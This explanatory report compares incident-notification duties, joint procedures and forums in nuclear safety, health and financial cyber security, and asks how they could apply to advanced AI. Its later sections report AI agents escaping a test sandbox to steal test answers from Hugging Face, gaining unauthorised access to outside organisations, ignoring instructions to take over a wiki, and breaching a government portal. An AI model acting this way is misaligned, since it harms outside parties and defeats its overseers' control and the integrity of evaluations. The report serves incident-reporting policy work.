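# International coordination on dangerous incidents: notification duties, joint procedures and standing forums, and their design for advanced AI

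## What notification duties, joint procedures and standing forums do

Radioactive dust, infections and malicious software can spread from one country to others. To deal with such risks, states have set up three kinds of arrangement with one another: duties to report dangerous events, response procedures agreed in advance, and forums that stay open between crises. These arrangements are most developed in health and nuclear safety, and looser in cyber security. States have only begun to build them for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026.

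Two nuclear events in Europe show how useful a notification can be. At 15:07 on 4 June 2008, the shift crew at the Krško power plant in Slovenia noticed coolant leaking from the reactor's primary circuit. They declared an "unusual event" at 15:56, according to the timeline in *Information on unusual event* (2008) by NEK, the plant's operator. The European Commission (2008) recorded an alert message from Slovenia at 17:38, while the reactor was still feeding the grid. The alert went to all 27 member states of the European Union (EU) the same day. A faulty valve had caused the leak, and nothing escaped into the environment.

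In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission, from a release that no government had announced. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which receives and passes on notices of nuclear emergencies, asked 43 states in the region about it, and none reported an event that could explain the cloud. Weather models pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia runs the Mayak plant for reprocessing spent fuel, but Russian authorities denied that Mayak was involved. In *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020) compared ruthenium from an air filter in Vienna with the known make-up of several kinds of spent fuel. More than two and a half years after the release, they concluded that it came from civilian reactor fuel, most likely during reprocessing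 at Mayak. The regulators' account, ENSREG's *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*, records that the amounts over Europe were small, so the main effect of the silence was to leave Europe uninformed. If the release had been larger, the silence would also have delayed measures to protect people.

### The three functions

A notification duty is a commitment made in advance to tell named parties about a defined kind of event within a set time. The trigger is the condition that makes notice compulsory, and the contact point is the office that sends or receives it. The duty supplies early information. For nuclear accidents, a treaty lists what to report: the time and place of the accident, the facility, the assumed cause, the quantity and composition of the release, the weather, the protective measures, and how the release is expected to behave over time. After the 2017 cloud, scientists had to reconstruct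 several of these items from filters and wind data. The quantity remained uncertain. One estimate put it at 250 terabecquerels (a terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second), while a commission convened by a Russian institute settled on about 100.

A joint procedure is a response plan that several organisations agree on beforehand so that they can act together without negotiating roles during a crisis. It can be as simple as a common form, but the wrong form can mislead the people who receive it, as happened after a leak at Slovenia's Krško nuclear plant. Slovenia's environment minister explained in DW's *Nuclear Alert* (2008) that the country's nuclear safety agency had used a form with the word "exercise" on it. The Austrian minister wanted to know why the neighbours most directly affected had received a test announcement. According to the environmental group Bellona (2008),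 Austria, Croatia and Hungary did not know for some hours that the incident was real, while the correct form, sent to Brussels, set off the EU-wide alert. World Nuclear News' *'Mistakes' in incident reporting trigger media frenzy* instead reports that the wrong form reached the EU system and made a minor leak look like a grave accident. On either account, Slovenia sent its notifications quickly, but the governments that received them still could not tell whether to check their monitors, warn the public or do nothing.

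A standing forum is a body or regular meeting that exists between crises and can be used during one. Through it, each party learns what the others know and intend to do, and learns that the others know the same about it. A written procedure provides this only until one party changes its plans. For example, two neighbouring states might agree that after any reactor alert they will both tell people near the border to stay indoors. If one of them switched to evacuation in its national plan some years later, each government would follow its own plan during an alert, and people on either side of the border would receive opposite orders. An annual meeting of the officials in charge would probably have caught the change.

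The EU's environment ministers happened to be meeting in Luxembourg the day after the Krško incident, so the Slovenian minister could explain the mistake there while his Austrian colleague pressed for answers. In the ruthenium case, an institute in the country under suspicion initiated the commission after the event. The commission met twice in early 2018 and reached no joint conclusion about the source, and ENSREG's request for on-site measurements received no positive answer. The lack of a ready forum doesn't fully explain this outcome, since the IAEA had existed for decades and asked about the source without success. A forum makes it easier for governments to share information they are willing to disclose.

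### The regimes that already exist

The nuclear regime rests on two treaties adopted on the same day in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. The first, the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), applies when radioactive material from an accident has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety there. A state must then "forthwith notify" the IAEA and the countries that may be physically affected. OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, including Russia. The ruthenium over Europe was so thin that a government could have argued that the duty never applied. OECD NEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* summarises the second treaty, a framework for states and the IAEA to send prompt help, which has at least 128 parties. The officials who operate both treaties meet every two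 years in Vienna. One meeting drew 268 participants from 113 countries, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Cooperation on Nuclear Emergency Preparedness*.

In health, the central instrument is the International Health Regulations (2005), or IHR, the binding rules under which states report health events to the World Health Organization (WHO). They cover 196 countries, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. A state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may become an international emergency, whatever its origin. WHO must maintain a global early-warning function and coordinate the international response. States amended the rules after COVID-19, and the new text took effect for 182 of the 196 countries in September 2025. It creates a committee in which the parties can discuss how the rules are working.

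Cyber security has contact networks and voluntary rules, but no general duty at the United Nations (UN) level to report incidents. interface's *The New United Nations Mechanism on Cybersecurity* describes eleven non-binding norms of state behaviour from 2015 and eight confidence-building measures, meant to make states less likely to misread one another, that were added between 2022 and 2024. Government experts recommended a directory of national contact points in reports of 2013 and 2015, according to UNIDIR's *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026), but the UN opened one only in 2024. Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024) reports that 92 states had named their contacts by May of that year.

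The UN has since added a permanent forum for the subject, the Global Mechanism on ICT (information and communications technologies) security. EU Cyber Direct's *The Permanent Turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* warns that the forum inherits old disagreements along with the existing rules, including the dispute over whether those rules are enough. Small states have a more practical concern. Vanuatu, where the same few officials must answer every channel, told the mechanism that confidence comes from "the certainty of what happens when one is used", according to the UN transcript. Vanuatu supports the contact points but objects that they lack procedures.

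### Preventing an accident and coordinating after one

None of these arrangements prevents the initial fault, such as a leaking valve. The preamble to the nuclear notification treaty mentions both preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, but the treaty's duties concern the consequences. At Krško, the crew's shutdown routine was meant to prevent an accident, and it would have worked just as well if nobody abroad had known of the leak. The notice was sent in case the routine failed.

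Both are needed because even good prevention sometimes fails. Suppose safeguards have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each dangerous episode, and a hundred episodes occur independently. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real episodes are not independent and nobody knows the true rate, but the calculation shows why a very reliable safeguard does not remove the need for a plan.

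In AI, prevention includes testing a model for dangerous abilities before release and withholding it until safeguards are ready. Coordination begins once a model has caused harm or escaped its developer's control, and companies, cloud providers and governments have to decide who tells whom and who does what. Isaak Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the developers of the most capable models, known as frontier AI, have put nearly all their planning into prevention. Their safety policies set internal thresholds, name the people who decide, and commit the company to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. Mengesha credits them for this but argues that they make no provision for events that cut across categories or companies. One example is a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but then fails to improve itself,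 so nobody can tell how dangerous the situation is. Another is a cyber attack that disables a laboratory's biosafety controls. In such a crisis, the people in charge would be having critical conversations for the first time, or without knowing how the others reason.

This description of the policies is plausible, but it rests on Mengesha's reading of a few leading companies' documents, mostly from 2023 to 2025, without a coded sample of policies or a count of their clauses. The paper also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both made proposals on transparency and coordination, mainly about security flaws. Anthropic has said that it may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This is a conditional rule announced in advance, as Mengesha wants, but it loosens a commitment and does not help anyone respond. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance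 2026* (2026) reaches a similar diagnosis and asks organisations to share the results of model tests, records of commitments and information about incidents, but it does not measure the gap either.

Mengesha argues that companies neglect readiness to respond because it is a public good. Its benefits spread over many parties, while the burden falls on the few who must slow development, narrow a release or pay for staff on standby. Suppose a round-the-clock incident desk costs a company 10 units a year and saves 3 units of damage for each of ten organisations, including the company itself. The desk ought to exist, since it saves the group 30 units, but the company does not build it because its own share of the savings is only 3. The other nine organisations reason in the same way.

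There are also drawbacks besides the expense. A company that publishes what it will do in a crisis gives up some room to bargain with regulators and rivals. Triggers set too low cause false alarms, which exhaust people's patience and create pressure to relax the rules, while triggers set too high let harm build up unnoticed.

The logic of public goods is standard economics, but whether it describes frontier AI depends on numbers that Mengesha does not provide. If the desk in the example instead saved its owner 12 units, the company would build it without any prompting. A developer that expects to bear much of the blame and liability for an accident may be in that position. The argument that developers will neglect such measures is stronger where most of the damage would fall on others, as is often true of damage across a border.

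The only experimental evidence in the paper comes from climate research. In games where players must together contribute enough to avoid a catastrophic threshold, contributions collapse when players are unsure where the threshold lies, even though they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Mengesha reads this as a warning for AI, where companies and governments disagree about how much risk is too much and cannot see what the others plan to do. The parallel is reasonable, but the games are about paying to prevent a disaster, so they do not test whether sharing plans improves the response after one has begun, which is the claim Mengesha's argument most depends on.

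### Why AI may be harder

Mengesha finds the same three functions in nuclear safety, health and critical infrastructure, and thinks they could be applied to AI, though the paper gives three reasons why this will be difficult.

One problem is that the categories are unclear. Rules can refer to a reactor accident or a cholera outbreak by name because each is a recognisable kind of event. A general-purpose AI system can do harm in many fields at once, or slowly, as when long contact with a chatbot damages the mental health of vulnerable people. Mengesha supports the point with good hypothetical cases, but they do not show that careful drafting cannot solve the problem. States faced a version of it in 2005, when they changed the health rules from a disease-based model to one that covers any hazard. The rules now require a country to share information about an "unexpected or unusual" event even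 when its cause is unknown.

Another reason is time. The older regimes learned from their failures, but Mengesha argues that AI may not allow this, because the possible harm is growing while the time to respond shrinks. This is a forecast, and the paper has no data on how fast AI incidents unfold. The alert in Brussels came about two and a half hours after the first sign of the leak in Slovenia, and the health rules give a government a day after its assessment to report. If a dangerous AI system can spread or act within minutes, both would be too slow, and the useful decisions would have to be made beforehand.

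The last reason is the lack of practice. Nuclear and health officials have had decades to use their systems and get to know one another. Nobody has that experience with frontier AI, and Mengesha wants the institutions in place before the kind of disaster that usually prompts their creation. The older regimes give mixed evidence on how long this must take. A treaty can come quickly. The nuclear notification convention entered into force on 27 October 1986, a month after its adoption, with three states bound by it. Learning to use a system well takes longer. The EU alert system that carried the Krško message dated from 1987, and after 21 years someone still used the wrong form.

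## Deciding which events must be notified: the rules in health, nuclear safety and digital security

A government must first decide whether an event requires notification. Rule-makers can define this trigger in four ways, which can be illustrated with a coolant leak like the one at Krško. A fixed list could include any leak from a reactor's primary circuit. A decision test would ask the officials on duty a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the leak is unusual and whether it could affect people abroad. A numerical threshold could require notification if the release exceeded a certain number of becquerels. Or the rule could let the state concerned decide, in which case it would notify if it thought the leak might matter to its neighbours.

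A list of notifiable events is quick to apply and hard to dispute, but it covers only what its drafters thought of. A numerical threshold is just as clear once somebody has measured the quantity, which may take days. Tests and judgement can cover events nobody foresaw, but two honest officials may reach different answers, and a reluctant government has more room to stay silent. Most rules in force mix these methods. For AI, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a different method, in which a developer would write out its argument that a model poses no threat to national security, then report any event that weakens a claim in that argument.

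### The health rules: from a list to a test

The 1969 health regulations covered a list of only three diseases, cholera, plague and yellow fever, as *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* notes. They therefore did not cover SARS, the respiratory disease that spread from China to other continents in 2003. The 2005 regulations replaced the list with an all-hazard duty, which extends to chemical and radiological events and to newly discovered or unknown agents, according to *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*.

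Officials decide what to notify with a flowchart in Annex 2 of WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)*. A short list survives in it. A single case of smallpox, polio from a wild virus, influenza of a new subtype or SARS goes straight to WHO. Officials must always assess cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, along with diseases of special regional concern such as dengue. They must also assess any other event of potential international concern, including one whose cause nobody knows. The assessment consists of four questions:

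1. *Is the impact on public health serious?* The answer is yes if cases or deaths are numerous for the place and time, if the event could have a high impact, or if the country needs outside help.
2. *Is the event unusual or unexpected?* An unknown cause is enough, and so is a disease that is more severe than expected or has returned after the country eliminated it.
3. *Is there a significant risk of international spread?* Officials look for links to similar events abroad and for anything that could carry the agent over a border, such as a patient's recent travel.
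4. *Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?* The answer is yes if similar events led to restrictions before, if exported goods may be the source, or if the event happened at an international gathering or in a busy tourist area. It is also yes if foreign officials or international media have asked about the event.

A country must notify WHO if it answers yes to at least two of the four questions, which is the case for 11 of the 16 possible sets of answers. If it answers yes to fewer than two, it does not notify WHO "at this stage" but must reassess when it knows more.

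Suppose a hospital has a dozen patients with severe pneumonia, two of the nurses who treated them have died, and the laboratory cannot identify the cause. Nobody has confirmed SARS or a new influenza, so notification to WHO is not automatic, but officials must assess the cases. The impact is serious, since Annex 2 gives cases among health staff as an example of high impact. The event is also unusual, because the agent is unknown. The country must notify WHO because the event meets two of the criteria. Officials don't have to settle whether the disease is likely to cross a border, which is hard to know in the first days.

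The older flowchart, in WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, mentioned unknown causes only in general terms. The 2024 amendments changed it to explicitly name clusters of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause, which is how COVID-19 first appeared. This changes little in law because the old wording already covered such clusters, but officials have less room to claim that the rule was unclear.

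States have disagreed about what the duty covers. When the United States accepted the regulations, it declared that they cover deliberate as well as accidental releases of biological, chemical or radioactive material. Iran objected that most states had rejected this reading during the negotiations. The United States also said it would not consider it practicable to report a health risk outside its territory if doing so would undermine its armed forces' operations.

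### How consistently officials apply the health test

A test built on words such as "serious" and "unusual" works well only if officials in different countries interpret them similarly. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues examined this in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011). They sent short descriptions of ten fictitious events to the offices that handle notices in 193 countries, and 142 replied. For each event, the officials answered the four questions and decided whether the regulations required a notice. Seven outside experts did the same, and the researchers used an answer as the standard if at least five of them gave it.

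For six of the ten events, between 76 and 91 per cent of the offices said they would notify. For the other four, only 54 to 60 per cent gave the most common answer. Agreement was high where common sense was enough, as with a SARS-like infection that killed health workers. The offices were divided over a moderate rise in dengue and over the local appearance of a form of the bacterium *Klebsiella* resistant to all antibiotics. Most respondents thought the resistant bacterium serious, so the decision depended on whether it was unusual, and doctors arguably expect resistance to grow. The experts reached no clear verdict on an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, an animal disease that people rarely catch, although 78 per cent of the offices would have notified it.

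The typical office identified four of the five events that the experts considered notifiable, but ruled out only two of the four that they did not. Nearly two-thirds of the offices departed at least once from the rule that two yes answers require a notice. Overall, they judged events notifiable less often than the rule required, finding two or more criteria met in 71 per cent of their assessments but considering only 66 per cent of the events notifiable. This seems to have helped, since under strict use of the rule the typical office would have ruled out only one of the four non-notifiable events and would not have identified significantly more of the notifiable ones.

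These figures rest on only ten invented events, and officials who know that researchers will see their answers may lean towards notifying. WHO paid for the study and employed two of its authors. The survey also measures what officials think they should report, which may differ from what they do report. A WHO audit had found that the national offices were not yet a major source of early information. Haustein and colleagues suspect that the obstacles are weak surveillance, poor flow of information and politics within countries, rather than the test.

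*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) examined whether the test gives the right answer, which is a separate matter from whether officials agree with one another. It used 175 real outbreaks and other events from a published list that ended in 2004. One investigator applied the four questions to each event using only the information available at the time. Three experts, who did not know the investigator's decisions, then judged with hindsight whether each event had been of international concern. They chose 46, and the test had flagged 44 of these, a sensitivity of 96 per cent. It had also flagged 80 of the other 129, so its specificity (the share of other events it correctly left out) was 38 per cent.

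Part of the reason is the way the test combines its questions. Each of the four main questions has several more detailed ones under it, eleven in all, and a yes to any of them counts as a yes to the main question. Suppose an official has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly answering yes to each detailed question, independently of the others. The chance of a mistaken yes is then 27 per cent for seriousness, 19 per cent each for unusualness and spread, and 34 per cent for restrictions. The official would notify about 26 per cent of entirely harmless events. Real mistakes are not independent, but small errors add up whenever there are many ways to reach a yes.

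The investigator's answers on seriousness and unusualness matched the experts' judgments in hindsight for only 50 and 58 per cent of the events, compared with 81 per cent for international spread and 96 per cent for travel or trade restrictions. Edelstein and colleagues conclude that the way to reduce false alarms is to tighten the first two questions. In the earlier survey, however, national offices disagreed most often on the question about spread. Both findings can be true, because one careful investigator may predict spread fairly well while 142 offices interpret "significant risk" in different ways. The figure for restrictions may also overstate how well that question works, because few outbreaks lead to restrictions and "no" is usually correct.

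In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (2021), 76 per cent of national offices said they had based their notifications mostly or completely on the Annex 2 test. Only 5 per cent said they had ever decided not to notify a potential emergency. Their reasons included a local outbreak with no risk of spread, late use of the test and, in one answer, "maybe fear of its impact".

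### Nuclear accidents: a threshold without a number

Under the 1986 nuclear treaty, the duty to notify in Article 2 applies when an accident meets four conditions in Article 1, which the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* reproduces. The accident must involve facilities or activities of a state, or of people or companies under its jurisdiction or control. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. The release must have crossed a border, or be one that may do so. It must also be one that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

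The treaty combines this test with a list of facilities and activities. The list covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", which on a plain reading includes reactors on ships and submarines. It also covers plants that make or reprocess fuel, waste facilities, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, radioactive sources in farming, industry, medicine and research, and radioactive power supplies in spacecraft. The list clearly covers the Mayak plant, so a legal case for not reporting the 2017 ruthenium cloud would have had to argue that the release was not significant enough to meet the test.

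Such a case is easy to make because the treaty doesn't define "radiological safety significance" or set a threshold for dose, quantity of radioactivity or concentration in air. The advantage of this is that words such as "likely" and "may" require notice while a release is still only a possibility, whereas a numerical threshold could let a state wait until it had measured the release. The disadvantage is that the state where the accident happened applies the test itself, and it has every reason to find its own accident insignificant. Another state that disagrees can ask for talks and, if these fail for a year, go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, provided that neither side has opted out, but by then the radioactive cloud will have long passed.

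The vagueness can also lead careful states to notify more than they must. Nothing escaped at Krško, so the treaty did not require Slovenia to notify anyone unless a release was likely.

The list of facilities and activities does not include nuclear weapons, so an accident with a warhead falls under Article 3, under which states "may notify" other nuclear accidents in order to limit the radiological consequences. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all declared that they would report accidents involving nuclear weapons, but the treaty does not oblige them to. This difference is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a fire that spreads plutonium over a border exposes the neighbours to the same contamination whether it started in a fuel plant or in a weapons store, but the government has a duty to warn them only if it started in the fuel plant.

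### Why the nuclear severity scale does not sound the alarm

The number from 1 to 7 that news reports often give for a nuclear accident comes from the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, or INES. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, according to NRC's *Event scale*, a page by the US nuclear regulator. The IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* describes the scale as a tool for informing the public, not a notification or reporting system for emergencies, although a rule that required notice from level 4 upwards would look much clearer than the treaty's sentence. States use the scale voluntarily. Each decides whether, when and how to publish a rating, according to the IAEA's *The INES Scale*, and the US regulator does not require nuclear operators to use it when they warn the authorities outside a plant.

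The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shows why. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the plant's power supply and cooling. Japan's regulator provisionally rated the accident at level 4 on 12 March. It raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7, the highest level, on 12 April, after experts had estimated the total release. Most of the radioactive material had escaped in March, so the April change reflected better knowledge of earlier events. On the evening of 12 March, with the rating still at 4, the government had ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. A treaty that required notice at level 5 would have let Japan wait a week before notifying other countries, and one that required it at level 7 would have let it wait a month.

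A severity rating depends on consequences, which experts can establish only after much of the event has happened, and early warning is most useful before then. INES is still useful because it gives the public one scale for very different events. States can also use it to rate events that harmed nobody but in which safety measures did not work as intended, so it can draw attention to near misses.

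### Financial cyber incidents: thresholds with numbers

The EU did set numerical thresholds for reporting digital failures and attacks in finance. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), banks, insurers and other financial firms must report major incidents to their supervisory authority, which passes the reports on to its counterparts in other member states where the incident matters. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines "major" through six criteria, each with its own threshold.

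| Criterion | A firm meets the threshold if the incident involves any of these |
|---|---|
| Clients, counterparties and transactions | More than 10 per cent of the clients using the service, or more than 100,000 clients; more than 30 per cent of the financial counterparties; more than 10 per cent of the average daily number or value of transactions; clients or counterparties of special importance to the firm or the market |
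| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints; likely failure to meet regulatory requirements; likely loss of clients with a material effect on the business |
| Duration | More than 24 hours in total; more than 2 hours' downtime of IT services that support critical functions |
| Geographical spread | An impact in two or more member states |
| Data losses | Damage to or exposure of data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements; malicious access that may lead to data losses |
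| Economic impact | Actual or likely costs and losses above 100,000 euros |

An incident is major if it has affected critical services and meets at least two of these thresholds. If a bank's payment system fails for three hours and a newspaper covers it, the bank has crossed the thresholds for duration and reputation and must report the incident, even if few clients noticed and the losses were small. The 100,000-client limit matters mainly for large firms. For a bank with 20 million clients, 10 per cent would be two million people, so the 100,000-client limit applies much earlier, at half of one per cent. An insurer with 600 clients crosses the 10 per cent limit when 61 are affected.

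Numerical thresholds make it harder for a firm to justify not reporting an incident, and a firm that lacks exact figures must estimate them. But most of the thresholds measure damage, and an intruder who is quietly exploring a bank's network may have caused none yet. The drafters of this rule, the most numerical of those discussed here, therefore added an exception for one kind of event. Malicious, unauthorised access that affects critical services and may lead to data losses is a major incident even if it meets no second threshold.

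Firms must also treat incidents that are individually too small to report as one major incident if they have occurred at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria. For example, a faulty software update might take down a bank's payment system three times in four months, for 50 minutes and at a cost of 40,000 euros each time. No single failure crosses the limits of two hours or 100,000 euros, but together they last 150 minutes and cost 120,000 euros, so the bank has to report them. The Commission reasons that repeated small failures can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk. Firms must check for such patterns every month, though the smallest are exempt. Neither Annex 2 nor the nuclear treaty has a similar rule for adding up minor events.

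Firms may also report a significant cyber threat that has not yet become an incident, but they don't have to, as with weapons accidents under the nuclear treaty. The threat must be highly likely to materialise, and it must have the potential to affect critical functions or other parties and to meet one of the main criteria for a major incident.

### False alarms and missed events

Any notification trigger will produce some false alarms, miss some events, or both. The table uses the 175 real outbreaks that Edelstein and colleagues studied to compare Annex 2 with a rule to report everything and with a hypothetical stricter rule.

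| Rule | Notices | Real emergencies caught | False alarms | Real emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report everything | 175 | 46 | 129 | 0 |
| Annex 2 | 124 | 44 | 80 | 2 |
| Stricter rule (invented) | 70 | 40 | 30 | 6 |

The best rule depends on how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to check a false alarm. Compared with reporting everything, Annex 2 avoids 49 false alarms but misses two emergencies, so it is better only if missing an emergency is less than 24.5 times as bad as checking a false alarm (49 ÷ 2). The stricter rule avoids another 50 false alarms but misses four more emergencies, so it beats Annex 2 only if missing an emergency is less than 12.5 times as bad.

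Every event in the sample was an emerging infection that scientists had already thought worth publishing, and about a quarter were real emergencies. For events like these, the figures suggest that countries should drop the Annex 2 test and report everything, because a missed pandemic would do far more harm than 25 wasted investigations. But health ministries also see a great many lesser events. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 events are real emergencies and that the test performs as well as before. It would catch between nine and ten emergencies and produce about 614 false alarms, so roughly one notice in 65 would concern a real emergency. Reporting everything would catch all ten but produce 990 false alarms. The test would then be the better choice unless missing one emergency were at least as bad as about 865 false alarms.

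A filter is more useful when real emergencies are rarer among the events that officials assess. In practice, officials discard most minor events before applying the four questions, and the number of notices has stayed low. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* counts 24 American events on WHO's secure website by the end of 2011, half of them related to influenza. With so few notices, WHO can tolerate a trigger that is wrong about two times in three.

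Financial supervisors have less leeway, because DORA applies to 20 types of firm across the EU. The European Supervisory Authorities drafted the thresholds and narrowed their rule on recurring incidents in response to concerns about the burden on firms, according to their *Final report on draft RTS specifying the criteria for the classification*.

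## Setting the notification threshold for AI incidents

Lawmakers have mostly tied reporting triggers for AI to harm. A company must report an event once it has killed or injured someone, or done serious damage. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three American states have since passed their own. The EU and American laws require companies to inform a public authority, but do not require that authority to warn foreign governments. A duty between countries would need its own trigger, and these laws are the obvious starting point for drafting one.

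### The definitions in law

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" in Article 3(49). *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) summarises this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Draft guidance by the European Commission (2025) treats the AI system's failure as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, or probably would not have.

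Two reporting duties use this definition. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to report incidents to the authorities of the member state where they happened. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that OpenAI and other developers signed in 2025, sets fixed deadlines for reports under Article 55.

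California's SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of them require actual harm. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control counts only if somebody is hurt as a result. The third kind is catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, requires no harm, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

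According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition but set a shorter deadline.

| Law | Reportable event | Deadline | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days after the provider learns of it; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure | From 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
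| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | In force; the AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |
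| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |

No US federal law clearly requires such reports. In October 2026, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, with a very different definition. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for advanced AI.) A "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that such an incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. The White House's AI task force has also said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and has put a Pentagon official in charge of designing the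 process.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents built on two of its models, at least one of them unreleased. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to a test environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible.

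Californian officials said that the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. In Arnold and Llerena's analysis, the agents arguably deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers, but they may have just used every available means without hiding anything. The condition excluding tests designed to provoke deception is arguably met, because this test was designed to measure hacking skill. The last condition is the hardest to satisfy, because a break-in with little financial damage falls far short of mass casualties.

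New York and Illinois adopted the same definition, so they would probably reach the same result. Their 72-hour deadline does not apply to an event outside that definition.

OpenAI notified the EU AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think the breach arguably led to none of the four outcomes that define a serious incident in the Act. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but they are not binding. Lawfare's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, argues that OpenAI did have to notify, though it warns that future incidents may fall outside the duty.

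Another dispute concerns the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the breach outside the reporting rules altogether. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a closed test. Laboratory tests are presumably exempt because they affect nobody outside the laboratory, which was not true of this test.

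### The EU inquiry

On 31 July, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reported that the Commission was discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The requests cover security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), external evaluation, and how providers monitor the use of their models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

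As of 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales, and said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission takes that route, it could fine both companies without deciding whether the breach was a serious incident.

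An event that became public in September falls further below the threshold. In May, thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions, took over a dormant German wiki and used it as a message board. Hennis finds that none of the Act's four outcomes fits. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) confirms that OpenAI nevertheless sent the Commission an incident report. The Commission would not say when OpenAI had sent it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI officials had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before Reuters exposed it. Companies do report events that the law may not cover, but they choose when to do so. OpenAI also waited a month to tell Australia that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal.

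### A framework tested on ten incidents

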